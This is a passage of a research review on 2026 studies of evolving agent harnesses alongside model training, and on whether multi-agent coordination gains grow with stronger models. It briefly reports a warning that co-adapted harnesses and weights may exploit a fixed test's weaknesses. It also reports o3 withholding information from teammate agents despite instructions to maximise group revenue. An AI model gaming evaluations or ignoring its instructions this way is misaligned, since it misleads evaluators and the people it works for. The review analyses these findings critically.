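Training didn't measurably improve the 9B model on the website tasks of WebArena-Lite. After training on successful runs, its score on unseen tasks went from 0.256 to 0.216 in the seed harness and from 0.344 to 0.327 in the evolved one, both within the noise. The best harness edit had kept a second web page in the context, and training can't supply a page that is missing from the context. Tian and colleagues suggest that training can reproduce the gains from edits that change a model's behavior, but not from edits that change its input. This is plausible, but the evidence is only one benchmark for each kind of edit.

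### Alternating between the two

If training absorbs a harness's gain, the next round of harness evolution might find something new to repair. *Co-Harness* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on three 30-problem mathematics competitions, in which the model could run Python code. In each round, a critic model traced failures to faults in the harness and proposed small patches. The system accepted a patch if it reduced the failure it targeted without making other results worse. The Qwen model then trained on its own good runs in the improved harness.

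The average scores for each model were:

| | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved harness, no training | 53.3% | 63.8% | 58.5% |
| After round 1 | 67.7% | 79.3% | 73.5% |
| After round 2 | 74.2% | 83.5% | 78.9% |

The first round added 15.0 points and the second added 5.4. Chen and colleagues call these gains compounding, and they did accumulate, but the second round was less productive, even relative to the failures that remained. The first round removed 36% of the failures present at its start, and the second removed 20%.

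The larger model kept gaining in the second round, though overall not faster than the smaller one. On AIME 2024, the 32B model gained 2.0 points and the 8B model only 0.7, which the paper attributes to the smaller model's limited reasoning. But across all three competitions, the 8B model gained 6.6 points and the 32B model 4.2. Each model's remaining failures fell by about a fifth.

Co-Harness doesn't test training alone, so its results can't show whether the two improvements add or multiply. A hand-built harness without training averaged 54.2%, only 4.3 points below the evolved one, so most of the later gain probably came from training. Some harness edits may also have been fitted to the test problems. In a 200-hour search on AIME 2024, the 8B model's harness went through 22 versions and reached 63.3%, the same score reported for that model on AIME 2024 before training.

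Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues (2026), in *SIA*, used a simpler order. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved the harness of an agent running on GPT-OSS-120B until progress stalled, then switched to training an adapter. The training was reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a high score more likely. The three tasks were to classify criminal charges, write a fast program for a graphics processor, and remove noise from measurements of gene activity. Higher is better on every row:

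| Task | First harness | Evolved harness | Evolved harness and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal charges, accuracy | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% |
| Processor program, speed score | 0.105 | 0.120 | 1.475 |
| Gene activity, quality score | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 |

Training helped on all three tasks after harness evolution had levelled off. But SIA, like Co-Harness, lacks a comparison with training alone. On the processor task, the harness search achieved so little that training might have done as well without it. The accuracy on criminal charges is also not an independent result, because the system calculated training rewards by running the model's programs on the test questions.

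Hebbar and colleagues argue that training gives a model knowledge that no harness edit can supply. Their gene-activity result supports this only weakly. The trained model added two lines of code that rounded the output to whole, non-negative numbers, since a cell can't contain a fraction of a molecule. The harness search never found this step, but anyone could have added the same two lines to a harness. Hebbar and colleagues also warn that because the harness and the weights both adapt to one fixed test, together they may learn to exploit the test's weaknesses in ways that fail when either the harness or the weights change.

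### Comparisons with each improvement alone

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *WHALE*, included the missing comparisons. Their method alternates short periods of training on the model's own correct runs with short Meta-Harness searches, in which Claude Opus 4.7 writes the edits. They used Qwen3.5-2B for search questions and mathematics, and the 4B version for chess puzzles:

| Method | Search questions | Mathematics | Chess puzzles |
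|---|---|---|---|
| Harness evolution only | 38.3% | 0.4% | 19.8% |
| Training only | 38.3% | 15.4% | 22.2% |
| All the training, then all the harness evolution | 43.0% | 15.6% | – |
| Alternating | 48.3% | 24.8% | 29.8% |

Training and harness evolution complement each other most clearly in the mathematics results. Alternating between them reached 24.8%, while adding their separate gains predicts at most 15.8%, since the starting score can't be below zero. Before training, the model hit its length limit in about 96% of attempts and rarely gave a final answer. Harness evolution alone couldn't prevent these overlong replies. After a little training had shortened them, a brief harness search raised the share of answers in the right format from 0.8% to 4.4%. Without training, a search ten times as long gained only 0.6 points.

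This is partly a floor effect, because the harness could do almost nothing until the model could finish an answer. The scores are also somewhat inflated, because Kim and colleagues report each method's best result on the test problems, and the mathematics test has only 60. Still, alternating also scored highest on each of the ten datasets that make up the three tests.

Doing all the training first gave a much smaller gain. The researchers think long training fits the model too closely to the old harness, which the search then replaces. The combined gain can therefore depend on how training and search are scheduled, as well as on the model and harness.

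Alternation can also go badly wrong. Wu, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *JoMoHa*, alternated long phases of training a solver and a separate proposer on ALFWorld's household tasks. The success rate rose from 83.0% to 90.5%, then fell over the next three stages to 31.5%. To find out why, they put one saved harness around the solver at two stages of the decline:

| Solver | No learned harness | Saved harness |
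|---|---|---|
| Earlier weights | 82.5% | 78.5% |
| Later weights | 48.0% | 31.0% |

The solver itself had become worse, and the same harness hurt the later solver more than the earlier one. In one task, the agent had to clean a sponge and put it on a cart. Because of a bug, the harness didn't detect that the sponge was already clean and kept sending the agent back to clean it. The earlier solver finished anyway, but the later one followed the bad guidance until it ran out of turns.

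Wu and colleagues then trained the proposer and solver together, using the result of each attempt to update both. This reached 97.0%, compared with 89.5% for training only the solver and 80.5% for training only the proposer. When they paired saved solvers and harnesses from this run, the final harness added 5.0 points to both an earlier solver (90.0% to 95.0%) and a later one (91.5% to 96.5%). The gains from training and from the harness were additive here, but the two solvers differed by only 1.5 points without a harness, so there was little chance to see an interaction.

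### When training undoes the harness's gain

The sharpest conflict comes from Yu, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models*. They evolved harnesses for Qwen3-Coder-30B on seven kinds of office and software work, such as auditing payrolls and approving budgets. They then trained the model to imitate successful runs by the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro, mixed with its own successes. The average success rates were:

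| | Old harness | Evolved harness |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 29.2% | 78.0% |
| After imitating Gemini | 35.5% | 63.1% |

Imitation training helped in the old harness but lowered the score on all seven tasks in the evolved one. Because the effect changes direction between harnesses, no rescaling of the scores can remove the difference. The comparison is of one training recipe used with each harness, and the two trained models may have different weights.

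The imitating model used a calculation method from the evolved harness in 76% of runs, up from 31%. But planning errors rose from 1% to 15% of its failures. In one payroll task, it found the correct answer but kept rechecking it and never submitted it. Yu and colleagues think that the model copied Gemini's way of planning without being able to carry it out, and that it no longer suited a harness that had evolved around its earlier habits.

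Training avoided the loss when Gemini rewrote only the step where one of Qwen's own runs had gone wrong, and Qwen trained on those corrections. Qwen's score in the evolved harness rose 1.7 points to 79.7%. That gain could be luck, but the method at least preserved the 48.8 points from the harness.

### Moving the gain into the weights

Some researchers want training to replace the harness, which would save the cost of running it on every task. Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Zero*, evolved a harness for each of three areas: spreadsheets, everyday apps, and chemistry, where the model predicts which ingredients could make a given molecule. They then turned each harness into guidance for a second agent, running on GPT-5.6 Sol. Qwen3.5-9B worked in a minimal harness while this second agent checked every step and replaced bad ones with commands that the minimal harness could run. Qwen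 trained on the corrected runs and then worked alone:

| Area | Minimal harness | Evolved harness | Trained model, minimal harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets | 31.0% | 39.0% | 44.0% |
| Everyday apps | 26.8% | 48.2% | 58.9% |
| Chemistry | 12.0% | 38.0% | 30.0% |
| Average | 23.3% | 41.7% | 44.3% |

On average, the trained model did slightly better without the evolved harness than the original model did with it. It also used 27% to 87% fewer input tokens per task. Chemistry was the exception, probably because the chemistry harness supplied facts about reactions and a program for checking molecules, which are harder to learn from examples than a working routine. Tian and colleagues found a similar limit when they tried to give a model the benefit of a second web page through training.

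The training method mattered a great deal. When Qwen trained directly on GPT-5.6 Sol's runs in the evolved chemistry harness, its score in the minimal harness fell from 12% to 3%, largely because it kept calling tools that were no longer available. Training on corrections made without the harness's guidance gave 11%, so the stronger model's help alone doesn't explain the gain. The table doesn't include the trained model's score in the evolved harness, so we can't tell from it whether the two improvements add to each other.

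*Harness-Zero* removes the harness after training. Adding a harness only after training seems to work less well. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) found that, on ALFWorld, this recovered little of the benefit of having the harness during training.

### How far this applies to a new base model

These experiments train existing models, most of them small, on narrow sets of tasks. A new base model brings broader knowledge and abilities, and it hasn't learned from runs in the user's old harness. Training the 9B model may therefore substitute for the harness more than an ordinary upgrade would, because the 9B model's adapter learned directly from that harness.

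A new model may still have learned many of the same general habits. For example, *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) trains its model in many small harnesses, because training in only one may tie the model's skills to that harness. It is unclear how well such training carries over to other harnesses. In *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (2026), training produced modest gains in the harnesses used for training but no significant gain in one held back for testing.

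Two tests put a much stronger model into a harness evolved for a weaker one. In one, using a harness from Tian and colleagues, Kimi K3's held-out score on DeepPlanning rose from 0.402 to 0.451, and its average number of steps fell from 23 to 10. The gain was less than half of the 9B model's 0.119, but the researchers ran this test on a separate machine and give no estimate of its noise.

Yu and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in the harnesses they had evolved for Qwen. Its success rate rose 9.2 points, from 84.4% to 93.6%, while Qwen's had risen 48.8 points. Measured in points, the stronger model and the evolved harnesses are clearly substitutes, but Gemini also had far fewer failures to remove. The harnesses still removed 59% of them, compared with 69% of Qwen's.

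## Do gains from coordinating several agents grow with better models?

A harness can run its base model as several agents, each with its own context, and give them different parts of a task or have them compare answers. Better models might make such teams more useful, because the agents would misunderstand one another less often, but might also make them unnecessary, because one agent could do the whole job.

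### Four ways to organise a team

Suppose the task is to estimate how a merger will affect a company's profits. A single agent would search the news, read the company's filings and write an answer, all in one context. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared this arrangement with four coordination structures. (Neither of the other groups led by a Kim in earlier sections took part.) The merger question would go through them like this:

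| Structure | How it would handle the question | Average turns per task in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 7.2 |
| Independent | Three agents work alone, and the harness joins their answers without comparing them | 11.4 |
| Centralised | An orchestrator (a managing agent) assigns news, filings and operations to three agents, checks their findings and can ask for more | 27.7 |
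| Decentralised | Three agents read one another's findings and revise their answers over three rounds to reach a consensus | 26.1 |
| Hybrid | An orchestrator assigns the work, and the agents can also question each other directly | 44.3 |

An evolved harness can contain any of these structures, since its control code decides how many agents to start and what each one reads. Automatic search for such structures began with systems such as ADAS (Automated Design of Agentic Systems) and AFlow, both from 2024. In ADAS, a language model writes new agents as programs, drawing on an archive of its earlier designs. AFlow searches a tree of workflows, which are programs that connect several model calls. None of the harnesses evolved in Xu's study divided the work among sub-agents, although the search allowed it.

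### Results on six benchmarks

Kim and colleagues ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in all five arrangements. Besides SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, they used Finance Agent (questions for a junior analyst), WorkBench (office jobs such as managing email and calendars), BrowseComp-Plus (finding facts across many web pages) and PlanCraft (making items in the game Minecraft). By their count, this gave 260 combinations of model, structure and benchmark. The average scores were:

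| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team structure | Worst team structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | 34.9% | Centralised, 63.1% | Independent, about 55% |
| WorkBench | 62.9% | Decentralised, 66.4% | Independent, about 56% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 31.8% | Decentralised, 34.7% | Independent, about 21% |
| Terminal-Bench | 34.4% | Independent, 35.0% | Centralised, 27.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 52.2% | Hybrid, 51.1% | Independent, 44.4% |
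| PlanCraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, 34.6% | Independent, 17.0% |

Relative to the single agent's score, the results range from a gain of 80.8% (28 points) on Finance Agent to a loss of 70.0% (40 points) on PlanCraft.

The run records suggest why these two benchmarks differ so much. In PlanCraft, a single agent can make a diorite wall in three turns: look up the recipe, move the diorite to the crafting grid and craft the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, which takes an instant, and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent did anything necessary. On a financial question, by contrast, a single agent worked through its sources one after another and didn't get far with any of them, while a team could study news, filings and operations at the same time.

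The teams probably also used more computation. Kim and colleagues allowed a single agent 10 iterations and a centralised team up to 45 (five rounds in which three agents had three iterations each), although they describe the budgets as matched. Their efficiency figures also imply that centralised teams used about three times as many tokens per success. The gain on Finance Agent therefore doesn't meet the resource rule of PACE, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's evaluation method, and better coordination may explain only part of it. The loss on PlanCraft is more convincing because the teams did worse despite being allowed more iterations.

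### What the regression can support

To predict the scores, Kim and colleagues fitted a formula with 20 coefficients. Some of its terms multiply two quantities, so that the effect of one can depend on the other:

| Interaction | Coefficient | p-value | p-value allowing for similar results within a benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-agent score × number of agents | −0.236 | 0.004 | 0.105 |
| Efficiency of the structure × number of tools | −0.096 | 0.002 | 0.205 |
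| Error amplification × single-agent score | −0.080 | 0.022 | 0.030 |
| Similarity of the agents' work × number of agents | 0.024 | 0.034 | – |
| Model ability × efficiency of the structure | −0.011 | 0.653 | – |
| Model ability × messages per turn | −0.016 | 0.457 | – |

(A p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if the true coefficient were zero. Error amplification is an estimate, from the run records, of the extra work that agents' mistakes cause. It is 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for centralised ones, but these figures don't count wrong answers. By that simpler measure, teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.)

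The last two rows are the most relevant to whether teams gain more from better models. They use an outside index of each model's ability, and both coefficients are close to zero, so the formula gives no evidence that the benefit of coordination rises or falls with general ability.

The well-known 45% threshold comes from the first row. Let S be the single-agent score and N the logarithm of one plus the number of agents, both rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The terms containing N are mainly

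0.040 N − 0.236 S N = N (0.040 − 0.236 S)

The bracket is zero when S = 0.040/0.236 ≈ 0.17, which Kim and colleagues convert to a score of about 45%. Above this point, adding agents lowers the predicted score.

That number is far less precise than it looks. The 95% interval for the coefficient 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so even if −0.236 were exactly right, the crossing point could lie anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it. If single-agent scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, that range would be about 19 points wide.

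Kim and colleagues call the threshold effect their most robust finding because the coefficient for the single-agent score remains significant when they account for similarities within benchmarks. But that coefficient is positive and doesn't involve the number of agents, so it means only that scores tend to be higher where a single agent also does well. The error-amplification term also remains significant and is more relevant. It suggests that structures prone to spreading errors do relatively worse when a single agent is already good.

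The formula explains about 37% of the variation in scores among combinations left out of the fitting (R² = 0.373). A much simpler formula, with only model ability, number of tools and number of agents, explains about 36% (R² = 0.360), so the study's coordination measurements add only about one percentage point. Each benchmark has a different number of tools, so that number works partly as a label for the benchmark. Each structure has the same efficiency and error figures on every benchmark, so five structures are too few to show which of their properties matters.

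The formula can still help in choosing a structure despite this low R². Within the benchmarks used to fit it, it correctly predicted the best structure for 87% of held-out combinations, compared with 20% for random guessing. It did worse with three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus. It predicted that the hybrid structure would be best for all three, but a centralised or decentralised team did better each time.

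### The same structures with weaker and stronger models

A more direct test compares the gain from teamwork for a weak and a strong model on the same tasks. Kim and colleagues publish the scores needed for this on two benchmarks. Each cell gives the single-agent score followed by the average of the four team structures:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 5% → 31% | 25% → 24% |
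| GPT-5 | 65% → 60% | 30% → 46% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 15% → 30% | 15% → 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% → 53% | 45% → 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70% → 45% | 25% → 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% → 66% | 60% → 44% |

On SWE-bench, teams helped the weaker OpenAI and Google models and hurt the stronger ones, so a better model and a team look like substitutes whatever scale is used to measure performance. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5 gained 16 points from teamwork and GPT-5 nano gained nothing, so there a better model and a team look like complements. The two Claude models showed the opposite pattern from OpenAI's on each benchmark.

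Each single-agent score comes from only 20 tasks and could be off by about 20 points either way. GPT-5 nano, for instance, solved one of 20 SWE-bench tasks on its own. If that run was unlucky, a team would seem to help even if teamwork did nothing, and a model with a lucky single-agent run would seem to lose from teamwork. Gains would then appear to shrink as the single-agent score rises, which would look like a threshold even if none existed. This weakens one of the study's main supports for the threshold, which is that it correctly described 94% of the cases on these two benchmarks.

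The later journal version has a stronger title, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026). The SWE-bench results fit that title, but the Terminal-Bench results don't consistently fit it.

### Coordination, extra samples and extra thinking

Taking a vote among several agents' answers often helps even if the agents never communicate. A single agent can also spend the same computation on a longer chain of reasoning. PACE counts a system as coordinating only if at least one model call receives the output of a separate line of work.

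To find a fair number of independent answers, suppose that K agents debate for T rounds. Each prompt has *c* tokens and each reply has *l* tokens. After the first round, every agent also reads the other agents' latest replies. The debate then uses

K T (c + l) + (T − 1) K (K − 1) l

tokens. An independent answer uses c + l, so the debate costs as much as

k = K T + (T − 1) K (K − 1) × l / (c + l)

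independent answers. With three agents, two rounds, 400-token prompts and 100-token replies, k is 7.2. A claim that debate helps would therefore need to beat a vote of at least eight answers. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi divides the team's lead over a single answer into three parts:

team − one answer = (vote of K − one answer) + (vote of k − vote of K) + (team − vote of k)

Only the last bracket measures coordination. An earlier study by Choi and colleagues, which he reanalysed, shows how much this distinction can matter. A single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average, and a five-agent debate reached 71.5%. A simple vote among the five answers from before the debate would have scored 74.7%, so the discussion lowered accuracy while using more computation.

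Nine published studies include 318 results that compare a team of agents with both a single answer and a vote or similar sampling method. Of the 123 teams that beat a single answer, 53 did not beat the sampling method. Teams scored an average of 4.2 points lower than sampled or resource-matched baselines, but only 0.7 points lower in comparisons that matched thinking tokens. These figures are not estimates for all multi-agent systems, since six of the nine studies set out to audit claims about such systems and one study supplied more than a third of the results.

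Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran a debate among five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, on 250 questions from MMLU-Pro. The debate scored 56.7% and used about 19,600 tokens per question, while a vote of 16 independent answers scored 58.1% and used about 14,000 tokens. The difference in accuracy could be luck, but the debate had no visible benefit. All five agents ended up agreeing on a wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers. The experiment can't show what extra thinking would have achieved, because this model has no separate reasoning mode.

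When all the agents have the same information, their messages can't add new evidence about the answer. The messages can still prompt useful computation, but so can drawing more samples. Communication has a clearer purpose if agents have different evidence, if an outside check can reject bad changes, or if different models make different mistakes.

PACE tested agents with different evidence on a puzzle in which the facts known to all five agents favoured a wrong answer, while the facts divided among them favoured the right one. Debate was right 18.2% of the time, and a vote using almost the same number of tokens was right only 1.0% of the time. One agent with all the facts scored 92.5%. Debate did worse than a version in which the agents received messages about unrelated puzzles, which scored 24.8%, about the same as guessing. The agents needed to communicate, but this model was bad at it,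 and all five agents mentioned all of their private facts in only 6% of the debates.

This way of analysing debates also gives a reason to doubt a universal 45% threshold. Suppose a round of discussion turns a wrong agent right with probability *a* and a right agent wrong with probability *b*. If a share *p* of the agents start out right, that share changes by

(1 − p) a − p b

which is negative when p > a/(a + b). A threshold of 45% requires a/b to be about 0.82, a value that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi fitted to Kim and colleagues' result and did not measure. If wrong agents change their minds twice as readily as right ones, the threshold is 67%. If they do so half as readily, it is 33%. A better model raises *p*, but it may also be better at recognising a sound argument, which raises the threshold. The formula therefore allows better models to gain either more or less from discussion.

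Searching for a team structure adds another source of false gains. In a PACE simulation with 20 structures, none of which was actually better, failing to account for the search led to a false claim of improvement 24.6% of the time. Separating the choice of structure from the final test reduced this to 2.0%. Using a system like ADAS to search for a team structure therefore requires the same precautions as other forms of harness evolution.

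### The cost of dividing the information

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, measured how much models lose when they have to share information. They gave two copies of a model different halves of a puzzle and let them exchange messages until they agreed on an answer. The collaboration tax is

tax = score of one agent with the whole puzzle − score of two agents with half each

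They tested 11 models on 32 kinds of puzzle, most of them easy for one agent. In a further control, a single agent received both halves as separate partial views and had to combine them. The average scores were:

| Type of puzzle | One agent, whole puzzle | One agent, both halves | Two agents, half each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial, such as finding a path through a maze | 74.8% | 69.9% | 42.6% |
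| Relational, such as answering questions about a family tree | 89.7% | 86.9% | 69.7% |
| Constraints, such as scheduling meetings | 86.7% | 84.1% | 73.8% |

Most of the loss occurred only when the agents had to talk to each other. In one street-map puzzle, an agent swapped the rows and columns of its map and reported walls that didn't exist. Its partner corrected some coordinates but never questioned the walls, and the error ended up in their route.

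Pairs of agents lost, on average, 44% of the single agent's score on spatial puzzles, 24% on relational ones and 15% on constraint puzzles. The weakest models lost about half of their score, while the strongest lost much less. GPT-5 fell from 99% alone to 93% in a pair. On constraint puzzles, two Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents did slightly better than one with the whole puzzle, as did two DeepSeek-V4-Pro agents.

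Sun and colleagues report that the loss falls steadily as models get more capable, with no exceptions. Their chart sorts the models by average score on these same puzzles instead of by an outside measure, so the perfect ordering is less impressive than it sounds. The large difference in loss between the strongest and weakest models is still good evidence that better models lose less when they divide this kind of work.

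A better harness can also reduce the tax. Sun and colleagues told the agents to name the source of each claim, ask a specific question, write down the combined facts and recompute the answer before finishing. These instructions removed about 38% of the tax (95% interval 24% to 52%) and shortened the conversations on average.

Upgrading only one agent in a pair also gave roughly two thirds of the gain from upgrading both. Two copies of the small model GPT-4.1 nano scored 35% and two copies of GPT-5 scored 93%, while mixed pairs scored 71% when GPT-5 started and 76% when GPT-4.1 nano did. An earlier study, *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), found that letting the stronger model start often helps, but it did not help these pairs. In Kim and colleagues' centralised teams, giving the better model to the workers helped more than giving it to the orchestrator. The difference was only 2 to 5 points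 in each of the three model families, on 100 tasks, so it could be due to chance.

The puzzles are artificial, and Sun and colleagues studied only pairs, but the same problem appears in programming. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), two models working together performed worse than one alone.

### When a capable agent doesn't help its team

An agent that can share information won't necessarily do so. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) built a game for ten copies of a model. Each agent had two tasks at a time, and each task needed four pieces of information that other agents might hold. A public list showed who had each piece. Agents could request or send pieces at no cost, and were instructed to maximise the group's total revenue. A simple program that requested everything it needed and answered every request completed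 204 tasks in 20 rounds.

To find out what went wrong for the models, Yadav and colleagues then automated one side of the exchange at a time. The scores for six of the eight models, as a share of the program's result, were:

| Model | Normal game | Replies automated | Requests automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 89% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 80% | 91% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 92% | 17% |
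| GPT-5 mini | 39% | 95% | 19% |
| o3 | 17% | 95% | 15% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6% | 14% | 30% |

OpenAI's o3 did far worse than the smaller o3-mini. Yet when replies were automatic, o3 could ask for information and finish tasks almost perfectly. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3 withheld information from other agents. GPT-4.1 mini had trouble both asking for information and sharing it.

The diagnosis is less clear for o3-mini. It answered about 95% of requests in the normal game, so withholding can't be a fixed habit of this model, but its score fell by two thirds when the system sent requests automatically. Those requests went to every agent that held a missing piece, and the extra messages may have changed the model's behavior.

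Across all eight models, general ability barely correlated with the group's result (r = 0.16). Eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, and all of them are now old. Incentives may explain the difference from Sun and colleagues' results. Sun and colleagues' two agents had to produce one shared answer, while each agent in Yadav and colleagues' game earned revenue only from its own tasks and gained nothing by helping. A small payment for sharing improved the models that had withheld information, and explicit instructions roughly doubled the scores of the models that had played badly. So whether a better model improves a team can depend on the rules the harness sets.

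### Where the two improvements help each other

Better models are most likely to increase the gains from coordination when no single agent can have all the information, for example because it belongs to different organisations. The agents then have to communicate, and stronger models usually lose less in doing so. Better models may also increase the gains on large tasks with separable parts. Hand-written sub-agents helped two strong models on ProgramBench, but the experiment didn't test them with weaker models, so it can't show whether the benefit grows as models improve.

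Better models are more likely to substitute for coordination when every agent sees the same material and the team serves mainly to catch mistakes. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but discussion can still lead it to abandon a right answer. The SWE-bench results fit this explanation, though the samples are small. On short tasks with a fixed order of steps, such as those in PlanCraft, teams lowered the average score in all three model families, so a better model may only reduce the loss.

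The 45% threshold is based on the single-agent score, which can't distinguish a better model from an easier task because both raise it. Those changes may affect a team differently. Extra computation also complicates the comparison. Kim and colleagues tested many models but didn't compare their teams with a vote using the same amount of computation. PACE made that comparison, but its main experiment used only one small model. A clearer test would run weak and strong models on the same tasks, alone, in a vote and in a team, with the same number of tokens for each.
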